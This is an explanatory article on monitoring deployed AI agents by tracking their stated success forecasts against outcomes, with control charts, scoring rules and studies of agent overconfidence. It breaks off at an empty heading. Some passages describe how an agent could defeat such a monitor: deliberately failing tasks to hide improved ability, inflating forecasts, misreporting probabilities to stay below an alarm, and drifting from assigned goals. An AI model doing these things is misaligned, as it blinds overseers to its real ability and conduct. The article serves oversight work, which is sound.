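# Monitoring deployed AI agents through their own prediction errors

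## What the monitor watches, and the statistics behind it

Prediction-error monitoring is a method for watching an AI agent while it works. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a web browser or code editor and acting on the results. Before each task, the agent records a prediction, such as a 70% chance of success. After the task, a source other than the agent, such as a test suite, a database or a person, establishes the outcome. The prediction error is the difference between the prediction and the outcome.

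If the agent states a probability p and the outcome y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the simplest error is y − p. At a stated 0.70, a success gives an error of +0.30 and a failure gives −0.70. If the agent succeeds in seven out of ten such cases, the errors average to zero. An agent can also predict what an action will do, for example that a command will change four files, and the operator can then count the changed files.

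A single error is almost uninformative, since even a perfect forecaster's 70% predictions fail about three times in ten. Operators therefore compare a long run of recent errors, which is much more informative, with a baseline of errors measured during a period they took to be healthy. An alarm goes off if the two differ by more than luck can easily explain. A large part of the method's appeal is that it needs no access to the agent's internals.

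### Calibration and discrimination

A record of this kind is usually judged by its calibration, a standard that comes from weather forecasting. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) examines what it means for a forecaster to be well calibrated. Of all the days on which such a forecaster gives rain a 30% chance, it should rain on 30% in the long run, and the same should hold for every other probability the forecaster uses.

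Predictions can be calibrated without being useful. Dawid pointed out that a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day would be calibrated, though those forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. They lack discrimination, the ability to separate cases that will turn out differently. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 95% success rate, and half are hard, with a 45% success rate. An agent that predicts a 70% chance of success on every task is calibrated overall. An agent that predicts 95% for the easy tasks and 45% for the hard ones is also calibrated, but only this agent's predictions help someone decide which work to check.

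Dawid's main theorem suggests a way to tell such forecasters apart. A coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, must expect its average forecast to match the actual frequency in any long enough test set of days. Any rule can select the days, provided that it selects each one before its outcome is known. The agent that always forecasts 0.70 fails this test on a set of only hard tasks.

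Dawid considered one consequence of the theorem destructive for the theory of coherence. A coherent forecaster who learns from each outcome before making the next forecast has to rule out being miscalibrated, however bad the record looks. Language models are hardly coherent in this strict sense, so the result does not apply to them directly, but it is still a good reason to have someone other than the forecaster track its calibration.

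### Control, false alarms and delay

Calibration describes a record as a whole. To detect a change in the record soon after it happens, the monitor uses a method from factory quality control. Walter Shewhart, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, asked how much a product's quality may vary before the manufacturer should worry. In *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, Shewhart (1931) invited the reader to write the letter "a" repeatedly. No two copies match, but one person's copies vary within a recognisable range. He called a phenomenon controlled when past experience lets us predict, at least within limits, how it will vary. He attributed variation inside the limits to chance causes and treated a point outside them as a reason to look for an assignable cause, a specific one that a person could find and remove.

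Shewhart had evidence that looking for assignable causes of variation improved quality. As engineers tracked down these causes in about thirty kinds of telephone part between 1923 and 1926, the proportion in control rose from 68% to 84% and the average defect rate fell from 1.4% to 0.8%. He also warned that no criterion for detecting such causes would be infallible.

An agent is "in control" when its prediction errors still follow the baseline, and any alarm in that state is a false alarm. An agent can be in control and still perform poorly or overestimate its chances of success. For example, an agent that succeeds at 40% of its tasks and predicts that rate is in control. So is one that has always overstated its chances by ten percentage points, if the baseline includes the overstatement.

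Average run length and detection delay also measure how well a monitor works. Kao's *Comparison of Several Procedures for Process Control* defines average run length, for a machine running at a given level of quality, as the average number of samples before a decision to adjust. For a healthy process, this is the mean time to a false alarm, so it should be long. Detection delay is the number of observations between a real change and the alarm, so it should be short. For any given monitor, a more sensitive threshold shortens both, so improving one worsens the other.

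Shewhart's limits apply to each point separately, so a small but lasting change can stay within them for a long time. In 1954, E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until their total is large enough to signal a change. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) applied Page's chart to the calibration criterion in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*. Their CUSUM uses only probability forecasts and outcomes, and it signals when the forecasts stop matching the outcomes. They designed it with an image classifier in mind, one that distinguishes vehicles from animals.

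*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) makes the case for doing this with language models. Xie, a statistician at Georgia Tech, proposes that people running a deployed model should ask "Has the system's behavior changed?" as well as whether a particular answer is good. In her formulation, each completed interaction yields a score, such as a calibration error. The scores follow one distribution up to an unknown moment κ and another after it. The monitor computes a statistic from all the scores so far and raises an alarm at the first time τ when that statistic exceeds a threshold b. If τ comes after κ, the detection delay is τ − κ.

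Xie points out that an agent's interactions affect later ones through memory, tools and user feedback, so successive scores are not independent. Factories have a milder form of this problem. For agents, the monitor may need to watch for a change in how each score depends on earlier ones. Xie is arguing for a research programme, and her article contains no experiment.

### A coding agent whose odds halve

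Suppose a coding agent does 50 tasks a day. In conversation it may be overconfident, giving an 85% chance of success on tasks when it completes only 70% of them. The operator can correct for this by reading every "85%" as 70%, which matches the true success rate. This correction was already common advice for poorly calibrated forecasters when Dawid wrote.

Then something goes wrong and the odds of success halve. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they start at 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. Halving them gives 1.17, which corresponds to a success rate of 1.17/2.17, or about 0.54. The agent goes on as before, and its corrected prediction stays at 0.70. A halving or doubling of the odds is a common choice for the size of change to detect. Franck and colleagues trace this choice to earlier work on charts for surgical outcomes, though they stress that the right size depends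 on the subject.

The average error per task has now moved from zero to about −0.16, and the expected number of successes per day has dropped from 35 to 27. If tasks succeed or fail independently, chance alone gives the healthy agent's daily count a standard deviation of about 3.2. If the operator sets an alarm for any day with 27 successes or fewer, a healthy agent would trigger it about once in 80 days, which is the in-control average run length. The impaired agent would trigger it on slightly more than half of its days, so the average wait for a true alarm would be just under two days. Lowering the threshold to 24 increases the average time between false alarms to roughly a thousand days and the average wait for a true alarm to about four.

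### Tasks, ability, goals and honesty

Many events could halve an agent's odds. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) names changes in an agent's context, tools, base model or environment. Xie's list includes new kinds of prompt, new users, updated retrieval sources, model updates and adversarial use. A single cause can have several effects, so to understand an alarm, the operator needs to know which of four things the cause has changed: the tasks, the agent's ability, its goals, or its honesty about its predictions.

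A change in the tasks, which statisticians call distribution shift, can change an agent's prediction errors even when the agent itself has not changed. In the earlier example, the agent succeeds on 95% of easy tasks and 45% of hard ones. If the share of hard tasks rises from a half to about 82%, the overall success rate falls from 0.70 to 0.54, with no loss of skill on either kind. An agent that predicts 0.70 for every task is now badly miscalibrated, but one that predicts 0.95 for easy tasks and 0.45 for hard ones is still perfectly calibrated, and a calibration monitor should not raise an alarm about it. *The Verification Tax* (2026) describes calibration as "a property of the model-world interface, not of the model alone". It proves that, as a result, checking whether a model is still calibrated requires fresh outcomes, and that the model's weights and training data are no substitute.

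An agent's ability can change too, through a model update, a broken tool or a memory full of stale notes. Its prediction errors shift if its confidence doesn't adjust to the change. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that assesses disaster damage from drone images. Over several hours, its classifications drift away from those of human assessors while its reported confidence stays high. If its confidence had fallen with its accuracy, the prediction errors would have shown no loss of calibration, though the agent would have been just as unreliable. An operator who cares about performance therefore has to count successes as well. Improvement can also set off an alarm, because an agent that succeeds more often than it predicts produces errors in the opposite direction.

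Goals are harder to monitor. Goal drift is a shift in what the agent is in effect pursuing, away from its assigned goal. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) gives the example of a research agent told to read papers that starts writing and sending emails. The paper distinguishes drift from ordinary refinement of a task. An agent fixing a login bug may reasonably update a related security library, but it has drifted if it starts speeding up unrelated database queries.

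Whether such behaviour shows up in the prediction errors depends on what the agent predicted and how the outcome was scored. If the agent neglects the login bug but still forecasts a 0.70 chance of success, it will fail more often than it forecast. If it fixes the bug but also does something unauthorised, the tests pass and the forecast looks fine. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) mentions an agent that buys stocks in breach of a "green" mandate because they are profitable. That agent could forecast its profits accurately every time. The same survey describes drift through inaction, such as failing to sell holdings that no longer fit the mandate, as more frequent, and in those cases the agent may have made no prediction at all.

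The remaining possibility is that the agent's stated predictions no longer match its own best estimates. An agent that inflates its chances to get more work is detectable because it will fail more often than it predicts, but more careful dishonesty may go undetected. Dawid considered a forecaster who tries to "cheat" by quoting probabilities other than his true assessments to appear better calibrated. He thought this might work to a limited extent but would not guarantee calibration in every test set an examiner might pick. Unlike a weather forecaster, however, an agent influences the outcomes it predicts. An agent that has become able to complete 90% of its tasks, and prefers to hide it, could fail on purpose often enough to keep matching its usual prediction of 0.70.

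Any of the four changes could explain why the coding agent stated 0.70 but achieved 0.54. The alarm shows that predictions no longer match outcomes, but identifying the cause requires more evidence.

### How direct the evidence is

No preprint up to November 2026 appears to run the whole monitor, from baseline to alarm, on an agent's own stated predictions. Separate studies cover its parts, and a few systems come close to the whole.

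Agents have had mixed results in predicting their own performance. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), the ranges agents predicted for their own scores contained the actual score only 32–61% of the time, while in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), training against outcomes improved agents' confidence estimates. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes monitors that use measurements of each step an agent takes, such as response time, retries and tool success, rather than the agent's stated predictions. *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) recommends continuously comparing predicted and actual success rates, and treats steady over-prediction as a possible sign that conditions have changed unnoticed. Those predictions come from a statistical model rather than the agent.

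*DreamLedger* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest working system, which is built for robots. The robot uses a world model to predict what it will find or cause beyond what it can currently sense. The system saves a fixed copy of each prediction the robot relies on, checks it against what then happens, and files the result by operating condition, region and how far ahead the prediction looked. When the record for comparable predictions is poor, the robot takes another look before acting. On a real robot arm, a series of new failures pushed a previously good record below a fixed threshold, and the system refused to rely on the next prediction. In simulated object handling, the method cut failures per prediction used by 4.8 percentage points compared with refusing the same number of predictions at random (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 8.7). This is good evidence that a running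 record of checked predictions can be worth keeping. However, the system uses the record to decide when to trust a prediction and does not try to detect changes in the predictor.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) deals more directly with language-model agents and their goals. The agent logs predictions before acting, and ordinary code checks them against what happens. Arjmandi measures goal drift separately, as departure from a plan. With an external store of commitments, the agent never abandoned its plan. Without the store, it abandoned the plan at essentially every step where the measure applied. The experiment was small, with three runs per condition on one game, and the agent completed no level in any of the project's 52 runs. The system tracks both prediction errors and goal drift, but nobody has yet tested whether the errors would have revealed the drift.

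## Asking an agent for predictions worth tracking

The coding agent in the earlier example stated its chance of success before each task. Its operator could instead have asked it to predict what the next command would do, how many minutes the task would take, how much it would cost, or whether the agent would break a rule. The operator also has to choose when to ask (before, during or after the work) and whether to ask the acting agent or a second copy of the same model, which looks at the task without carrying it out.

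An agent's prediction has to be recorded before the agent can see the outcome. An agent that sees its tests fail and then puts its chance of success at 5% is reporting a result, and its error will be small however badly it forecasts. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) measured how much evidence of the outcome can help by asking agents how long a finished task had taken. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07 when it could see timestamps, and by a factor of 5.4 when it had no time cues. Recording predictions early also stops anyone from quietly dropping the forecasts that turned out badly, which would break Dawid's rule that an examiner must select each case before its outcome is known.

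### Forecasts of success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, compared predictions requested at several different times for the same tasks. They randomly selected 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems whose solutions change about four files on average. Three models attempted the tasks, and a second copy of each model estimated the chance of success. The second copy could read the code and its history but could not run or change anything, so it could not see test results.

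| Model | Actual success | Predicted before starting | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters | On the finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

All three models were badly overconfident, both before starting and when they reviewed the finished patch. They were also poor at telling successful attempts from failed ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. GPT scored 0.62 before starting and 0.58 when reviewing the patch. Gemini's score fell from 0.53 to 0.51, and Claude's from 0.64 to 0.55.

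Oddly, the forecasts were worse after the reviewer had seen the patch, but 100 tasks are too few to settle whether the patch made them worse. None of the differences between the scores before and after is statistically significant, and the 95% interval for GPT's first score runs from 0.50 to 0.75. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, the forecast rose from 45% to 82% after the reviewer saw a patch that then failed.

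Confidence fell during 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but it fell about as much on runs that succeeded as on runs that failed. Claude's confidence dropped slightly further on its successes (by 0.46) than on its failures (by 0.38). A drop was therefore not a reliable sign of trouble, and an operator who stopped runs when confidence fell would have stopped some that were going to succeed.

The table also shows a risk for anyone building a monitor, because changing when the question is asked can move the average error more than a change in the agent does. If the operator moved the question from the quarter mark to the three-quarter mark, Claude's average error (outcome minus prediction) would go from −0.31 to +0.10 with no change in the agent. Halving the coding agent's odds moved its average error by only 0.16.

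Wording has a similar effect. Telling the reviewing copy to look for bugs before giving a number reduced the average overestimate by 13 to 15 points, at roughly twice the cost per task. For GPT, the bug search added no information, because confidence fell by about the same amount on patches that passed and patches that failed. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on patches that failed, as it should, but the difference could again be due to chance.

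Platt scaling, a simple statistical correction, improved GPT's calibration more than the bug hunt did. It fits a curve that converts stated probabilities into corrected ones. It reduced GPT's expected calibration error, the average gap between stated and actual success rates across groups of similar predictions, to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt. The 0.01 probably understates the remaining error. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would usually score worse than that on 100 new tasks, so the result may partly reflect testing the curve on data close to what it was fitted on. Still, the correction easily removed the large, consistent part of GPT's overconfidence.

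### What a correction can and cannot repair

The operator in the earlier example corrected overconfidence by reading "85%" as 70%. The same method works if an agent states 99% on easy tasks and 80% on hard ones but succeeds on 95% and 45% of them, respectively. But if the agent states 90% on every task, a rule can only replace 90% with another single number, and the best choice is 70% if half the tasks are easy and half are hard. No rule can recover the difference between the tasks, because the agent never expressed it. For the same reason, a correction that preserves the order of predictions doesn't change AUROC.

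A flat forecast makes a drop in success harder to detect, even when the mix of tasks stays the same. If the agent forecasts 0.70 for every task, the variance of each error is 0.70 × 0.30, or 0.21. If it forecasts 0.95 for half the tasks and 0.45 for the other half, the variance is the average of 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.45 × 0.55, or about 0.15. The number of tasks needed to detect a given small drop in average success is roughly proportional to this variance, so the monitor would need about 30% fewer tasks with the second set of forecasts.

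If an agent always predicts the same chance of success, its predictions add no information. Its prediction error is then its success rate minus a constant, and the operator could chart the success rate without asking for predictions. Gemini, whose forecasts before starting a task averaged 99%, comes close to this.

### Other agents and other tasks

Models are overconfident in other studies too, but they are sometimes better at telling which tasks they can solve. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at separating the tasks they could solve from the rest. The study had to turn off hidden reasoning, because a model that can think at length may solve a short task first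 and then "predict" the result.

Barkan and colleagues then tested models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 longer programming tasks, and asked the acting model for a new estimate after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 had grown less confident during Kaddour and colleagues' SWE-bench Pro experiment. The two experiments used different models, tasks and questions. Kaddour and colleagues prompted a second copy of the model to look for signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt. Only four of Barkan and colleagues' ten models distinguished successes from failures significantly better after submitting their work than at the first step.

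A third experiment bears on whether an agent should see its own record. The researchers offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, with a dollar for success and a dollar's penalty for failure, and chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its forecasts somewhat and learned to accept about half the contracts. GPT 4.1 barely changed. Both made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates, but the estimates were too high. Showing an agent its results can therefore change the forecasts a monitor tracks, by an amount that depends on the model.

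*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested agents that work by typing commands into a terminal. Each model forecast its success from the task description alone. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, overestimated its success by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. Two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted 88%, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

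These results are more encouraging for monitoring than they look. GLM-5.2's success rate was about 10 points lower on the harder benchmark, but its forecasts were lower too, so its average error differed by only about two points between the benchmarks. The small models' forecasts also fell, by most of the amount that their success rates did. If that holds in deployment, a shift to harder work would change an agent's prediction errors much less than its success rate.

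The best discrimination between right and wrong answers comes from web research. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) had five models state their confidence at every step of long searches and difficult exam questions. Confidence at the final step reached an average AUROC of 0.85, but none of the measures tested halfway through exceeded 0.60. Agents often abandon one line of search for another, so their confidence halfway may concern a path they later drop. An agent at the end of a search can probably see whether its answer fits the clues, whereas a coding agent can't see hidden tests. The paper recommends using final confidence to decide whether to restart a search, rather than interrupting it midway.

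Newer models still review finished code unreliably. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 77% of wrong solutions and rejected 8% of correct ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra rejected 58% of correct solutions and 60% of wrong ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two. These results are for finished code, however, and there is little evidence on how well the newest models forecast success before starting.

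An operator with access to a model's internals can also estimate confidence from its internal representations. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compares these estimates with ones drawn from the model's output probabilities. The internal estimates had the best AUROC in all nine combinations of model and environment, but getting them is much less simple than asking the agent for a prediction.

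### Training an agent to forecast

Training can improve an agent's ability to tell runs that will succeed from runs that will fail. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its confidence at each step of household tasks, text games and online shopping. The reward for a confidence c was 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 if the whole task eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. On recorded runs, AUROC, a measure of this ability, rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85.

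Some of that gain is less impressive than it sounds, because a crude predictor that used only how far a run had gone and how much the agent had written scored between 0.79 and 0.86. It matched or beat the trained agent in two of the three environments. When Hathidara trained the agent on live household tasks and looked only at its first three steps, AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.10. Calibration improved more clearly, with the expected error falling from 0.42 to below 0.12.

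The trained agent mostly learned to recognise, from its first step, which tasks it would fail. It was much weaker at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Recognising hard tasks is the more useful skill for monitoring, because it keeps a change in the workload from looking like a decline in the agent. We don't know whether this result carries over to frontier models. Rewarding an agent for accurate forecasts also gives it a reason to make outcomes match them.

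### Time and cost

Running time is easier to check than success because a clock can measure it, so nobody has to grade the work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three recent models, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, how long each of 222 tasks would take them, and timed separate runs. Most forecasts were too long. On average, Sol overestimated by a factor of about three, and the other two by factors of 1.3 to 1.4.

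Forecasts rose roughly in proportion to actual running times, so the consistent part of the error can be corrected. Individual forecasts still varied widely, and Astra's were typically off by a factor of 2.9. An earlier study, *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), found overestimates by a factor of four to seven. The models it tested did no better than chance at picking the slower of two tasks when the tasks' apparent complexity was misleading.

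A question about how long a task will take has to specify whether it means the agent's time or a skilled human's. In a preliminary test, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that Fable 5's estimates were about four times longer for a skilled human than for itself. The agent's running time also depends on the speed of the provider's servers, so heavy demand at a data centre could set off a false alarm.

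Token counts avoid the problem with servers, but agents forecast them poorly. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and providers charge by them. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), eight models inspected 500 programming tasks and estimated how many tokens they would use. The correlation between estimated and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and every model guessed too low. Forecasts can also be expensive. Two older Claude models spent more than twice as much on the forecast as on the task, while GPT-5.2 spent less than 6% as much on the forecast as on the task.

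The prompt in *TokenCast* (2026) usefully specifies that any inspection the model does to prepare its estimate is not part of the run it is estimating. Without this instruction, one model may count its preparation and another may not.

### The effects of an action

Forecasting what the next action will do could help with the cases that success forecasts miss, such as the agent that fixes the login bug but also does something unauthorised. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such forecasts in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They gave seven models the history of a recorded run and a proposed action, and asked whether that action, or one several steps later, would break a safety rule. The runs came from digital office work and simulated household tasks.

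Overall accuracy was a poor guide. Most actions are harmless, so a model can be right most of the time while missing many violations. If 5 actions in 100 break a rule, a model that always predicts "safe" is 95% accurate and catches no violations. Several models also caught far fewer violations when predicting beyond the immediate action, even where their accuracy held steady. A monitor should therefore request predictions for one action at a time and count missed violations separately from false warnings.

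The study mainly examines what happens when such forecasts guide the agent. With one model, replacing the explanation of each forecast with irrelevant text raised the safety score by 3.5 points and cut task completion by 10.5. Reversing the forecasts gave a safety score of 90 out of 100, but completion fell to 14. Some of the apparent benefit of prediction therefore seems to come from obstructing the agent. In other runs, an agent took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation and went ahead without checking further. Using forecasts to block actions also increased token use about sixfold in office work and threefold in household tasks.

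An operator who is monitoring an agent has good reason to keep the forecast from the acting agent, because a forecast that changes the next action also changes the outcome it will be compared with.

### The agent's own conduct

Goal drift is a change in behavior, so it would help if agents could predict how they will behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether they can, using nine evaluations on topics including bias, giving in to pressure, cheating, lying and tool misuse. They tested six small to mid-sized models once each and three frontier models both with and without extra reasoning, for a total of twelve model entries.

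In one evaluation, a model answers questions on many subjects, and a simulated user then disputes its correct answers. The model has to predict how often it will back down on each subject. The researchers scored each set of predictions by its correlation with the measured rates, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

When models predicted their own behaviour from a description of the situation alone, the average correlation between their predictions and their behaviour was +0.04. Seeing the exact test items raised it to +0.24. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" with the same items gave a correlation of +0.28, statistically indistinguishable from +0.24. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better still, at +0.35. A model's predictions fitted its own behaviour barely more closely than they fitted other models' behaviour (+0.27 against +0.25).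 The frontier models' reports about themselves were not detectably more accurate than the smaller models'.

Asking about the model itself did have one clear effect. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description estimated their own rate as 0.15 lower than the rate for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar also tried training models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to make narrow predictions, but the training also changed their behaviour, so the predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

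Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give a more general reason for doubt. A model answering a question about a scenario reads a short, tidy description and picks a reply, whereas an agent in that situation has to work out what matters from messages, files and logs, and can act through tools. They concede that the evidence is preliminary, but their argument is a reason to ask an agent about a specific action in its real setting rather than about the agent's character.

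An operator can still monitor an agent's conduct. If the agent always predicts that it will break no rules and then starts breaking them, its prediction errors will grow. But the operator would learn as much by counting violations, and both methods depend on someone noticing them.

### A procedure for asking

No study has tested the following procedure as a whole, but each step follows from the results above.

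1. **Ask before the work starts.** Give a second copy of the agent's model the task and read-only access to the files, then ask for one number. If the operator also wants a forecast on the finished work, it should go in a separate record.

2. **Name the result and who will check it.** For a coding agent, the question might read: "What is the probability, from 0 to 100, that the project's hidden tests will all pass after an agent built on your model attempts this task? Your inspection now is not part of that attempt." "Will this go well?" is too vague to score.

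3. **Add quantities that a machine can check.** Running time or tokens are cheap to record. Before a risky action, ask about a specific effect, such as whether a command will change any file outside a given folder. Count rule violations directly, and don't rely on the agent's promises about its own conduct.

4. **Store the answer where the agent cannot edit it.** Save the time, the model version and the exact wording with it. Mark missing answers as missing. Hathidara's software filled them in as 50%, and before training the small model gave a readable confidence in only 8% of its shopping samples. A chart of those numbers would mostly have tracked the filler.

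5. **Keep the forecast out of the agent's sight**, and don't use it to choose which tasks to run. If the operator skips every task with a low forecast, nobody finds out whether those forecasts were right.

6. **Measure discrimination before relying on the forecasts.** A hundred tasks left GPT's AUROC somewhere between 0.50 and 0.75; four hundred would roughly halve that range. If the score stays near 0.5, track the success rate instead. If it is clearly higher, fit a correction for overconfidence on some of the tasks and check it on the others.

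7. **Then leave the arrangement alone.** A new wording, a different moment or another model answering can each shift the average error as much as a real fault would. After any such change, the old errors are no longer a fair comparison.

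## Scoring each prediction once the outcome is known

When a task finishes, the operator has the stored probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 or 0. Throughout, p is the corrected probability, so an "85%" from the overconfident coding agent counts as 0.70. The monitor turns each pair into a single score that can be averaged over many tasks. Some scores change when nothing is wrong with the agent or fail to change when something is.

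### Three scores

The signed error is y − p. The Brier score is its square, (y − p)², which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for a wrong forecast made with certainty. The logarithmic score is −ln p after a success and −ln(1 − p) after a failure, so it depends only on the probability the agent gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower Brier and logarithmic scores are better. If the coding agent's odds of success halve but it keeps stating 0.70, the scores change as follows.

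| Score | After a success | After a failure | Average at 70% success | Average at 54% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed error | +0.30 | −0.70 | 0 | −0.16 |
| Brier | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Logarithmic | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

The choice of score makes no difference for this agent because its forecast never varies. Each score therefore takes only two values, and a chart of one score is a rescaled chart of another. The scores behave differently when the forecasts vary.

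The Brier and logarithmic scores are proper scoring rules. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the distribution it believes. If the true chance of success is q and the agent states p, its expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. The absolute error, |y − p|, is not proper. An agent that believes the chance of success is 0.70 can expect an absolute error of 0.42 if it says so, but only 0.30 if it claims to be certain of success. The signed error shows which way the forecasts are wrong on average, but it doesn't measure their quality, because large errors in opposite directions cancel.

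A proper score can stop encouraging honest probabilities when a reward depends on staying on one side of a threshold. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes a football forecasting tournament in his university department. With a few games to go, he protected his lead by submitting more cautious probabilities than the ones he had calculated. An operator who rewards an agent for keeping its score below an alarm limit gives the agent a similar incentive to misreport its probabilities.

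Under the logarithmic score, a failure after a 99% forecast of success scores 4.6, but a failure after a 100% forecast scores infinity, which makes any average that includes it infinite. This would happen in practice, because Gemini was nearly certain of success on programming tasks it mostly failed. The operator can prevent it by limiting forecasts to a range such as 1% to 99% before scoring them.

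### When tasks become harder to call

A perfectly calibrated forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.05 at p = 0.05 or p = 0.95. The raw score therefore rises when outcomes become less predictable, even if the forecasts stay perfectly calibrated.

The agent that correctly gives easy tasks a 0.95 chance of success and hard ones 0.45 has an average Brier score of 0.15 when the two kinds are equally common. If the share of hard tasks rises to 82%, the score rises to 0.21, though the agent is as skilled and as well calibrated as before. If the new tasks were nearly impossible and the agent correctly gave them 0.05, its Brier score would improve even though it failed almost all of them. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores between sets of events that happen with different frequencies.

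Subtracting the expected value removes the problem:

(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (y − p)(1 − 2p)

*Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) uses this identity to explain Spiegelhalter's Z-statistic, a standard calibration test. The adjusted score averages zero whenever the forecasts are calibrated, whatever the mix of tasks. For the coding agent, this average rises from 0 to 0.064 when the odds halve.

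The right-hand side is the signed error multiplied by a weight, 1 − 2p. This weight is zero at p = 0.5 and changes sign there, so the adjusted Brier score may not reflect a drop in the agent's success rate. Suppose an agent states 0.70 on half its tasks and 0.30 on the rest, and its success rate falls by 0.16 on both halves. The mean signed error falls to −0.16, but the adjusted Brier score still averages zero because the two halves cancel.

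The signed error can miss changes too. If success on easy tasks falls from 95% to 75% while success on hard tasks rises from 45% to 65%, the signed errors average zero, but the adjusted Brier score rises to 0.10. The two measures take almost no compute, so the operator may as well keep both.

### What the Brier score is made of

Over a large batch of tasks, the Brier score splits into three parts. Group the tasks by stated probability. Let w be a group's share of all tasks, p its stated probability, q its actual success rate, and ȳ the success rate over all groups. Then

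Brier = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The Brier score, for which lower is better, can be split into three terms. The first is miscalibration, the gap between stated and actual success rates. The second is resolution, which measures how far success rates differ from the overall rate when predictions are grouped by stated probability. Higher resolution lowers the score because it means the predictions better separate likely successes from likely failures. The third is outcome uncertainty, which depends only on how often the agent succeeds. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits this split to Murphy in 1973.

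*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the decomposition of the average score in two steps. Within a group of predictions that share the probability p and have success rate q, the average score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Averaged over the groups, q(1 − q) equals ȳ(1 − ȳ) minus the variance of the groups' success rates around the overall success rate ȳ.

Here is the split for three agents that each succeed on 95% of easy tasks and 45% of hard ones, with equal numbers of both.

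| Stated on easy / hard tasks | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 / 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 / 0.45 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 / 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The first and third agents have the same Brier score, but a correction for overconfidence could turn only the third into the second.

The split also shows why the coding agent's score rose when its odds of success halved. Miscalibration accounts for only 0.026 of the 0.064 increase. The other 0.038 arises because outcomes are harder to predict at a 54% success rate than at a 70% one.

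The split is unreliable for small batches. With 100 tasks in ten equal groups, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated agent a miscalibration term of about 0.02, nearly as large as the term from halved odds. The split therefore works better for a monthly review than for an alarm on each task.

An agent that always states its average success rate, like the first in the table, is perfectly calibrated but gives the monitor almost no information, because its errors look the same whether the tasks got harder or the agent got worse. It is even less useful if it updates that average, because once it starts stating 0.54, its errors average zero again, even though it now completes 27 tasks a day instead of 35.

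### Durations and costs

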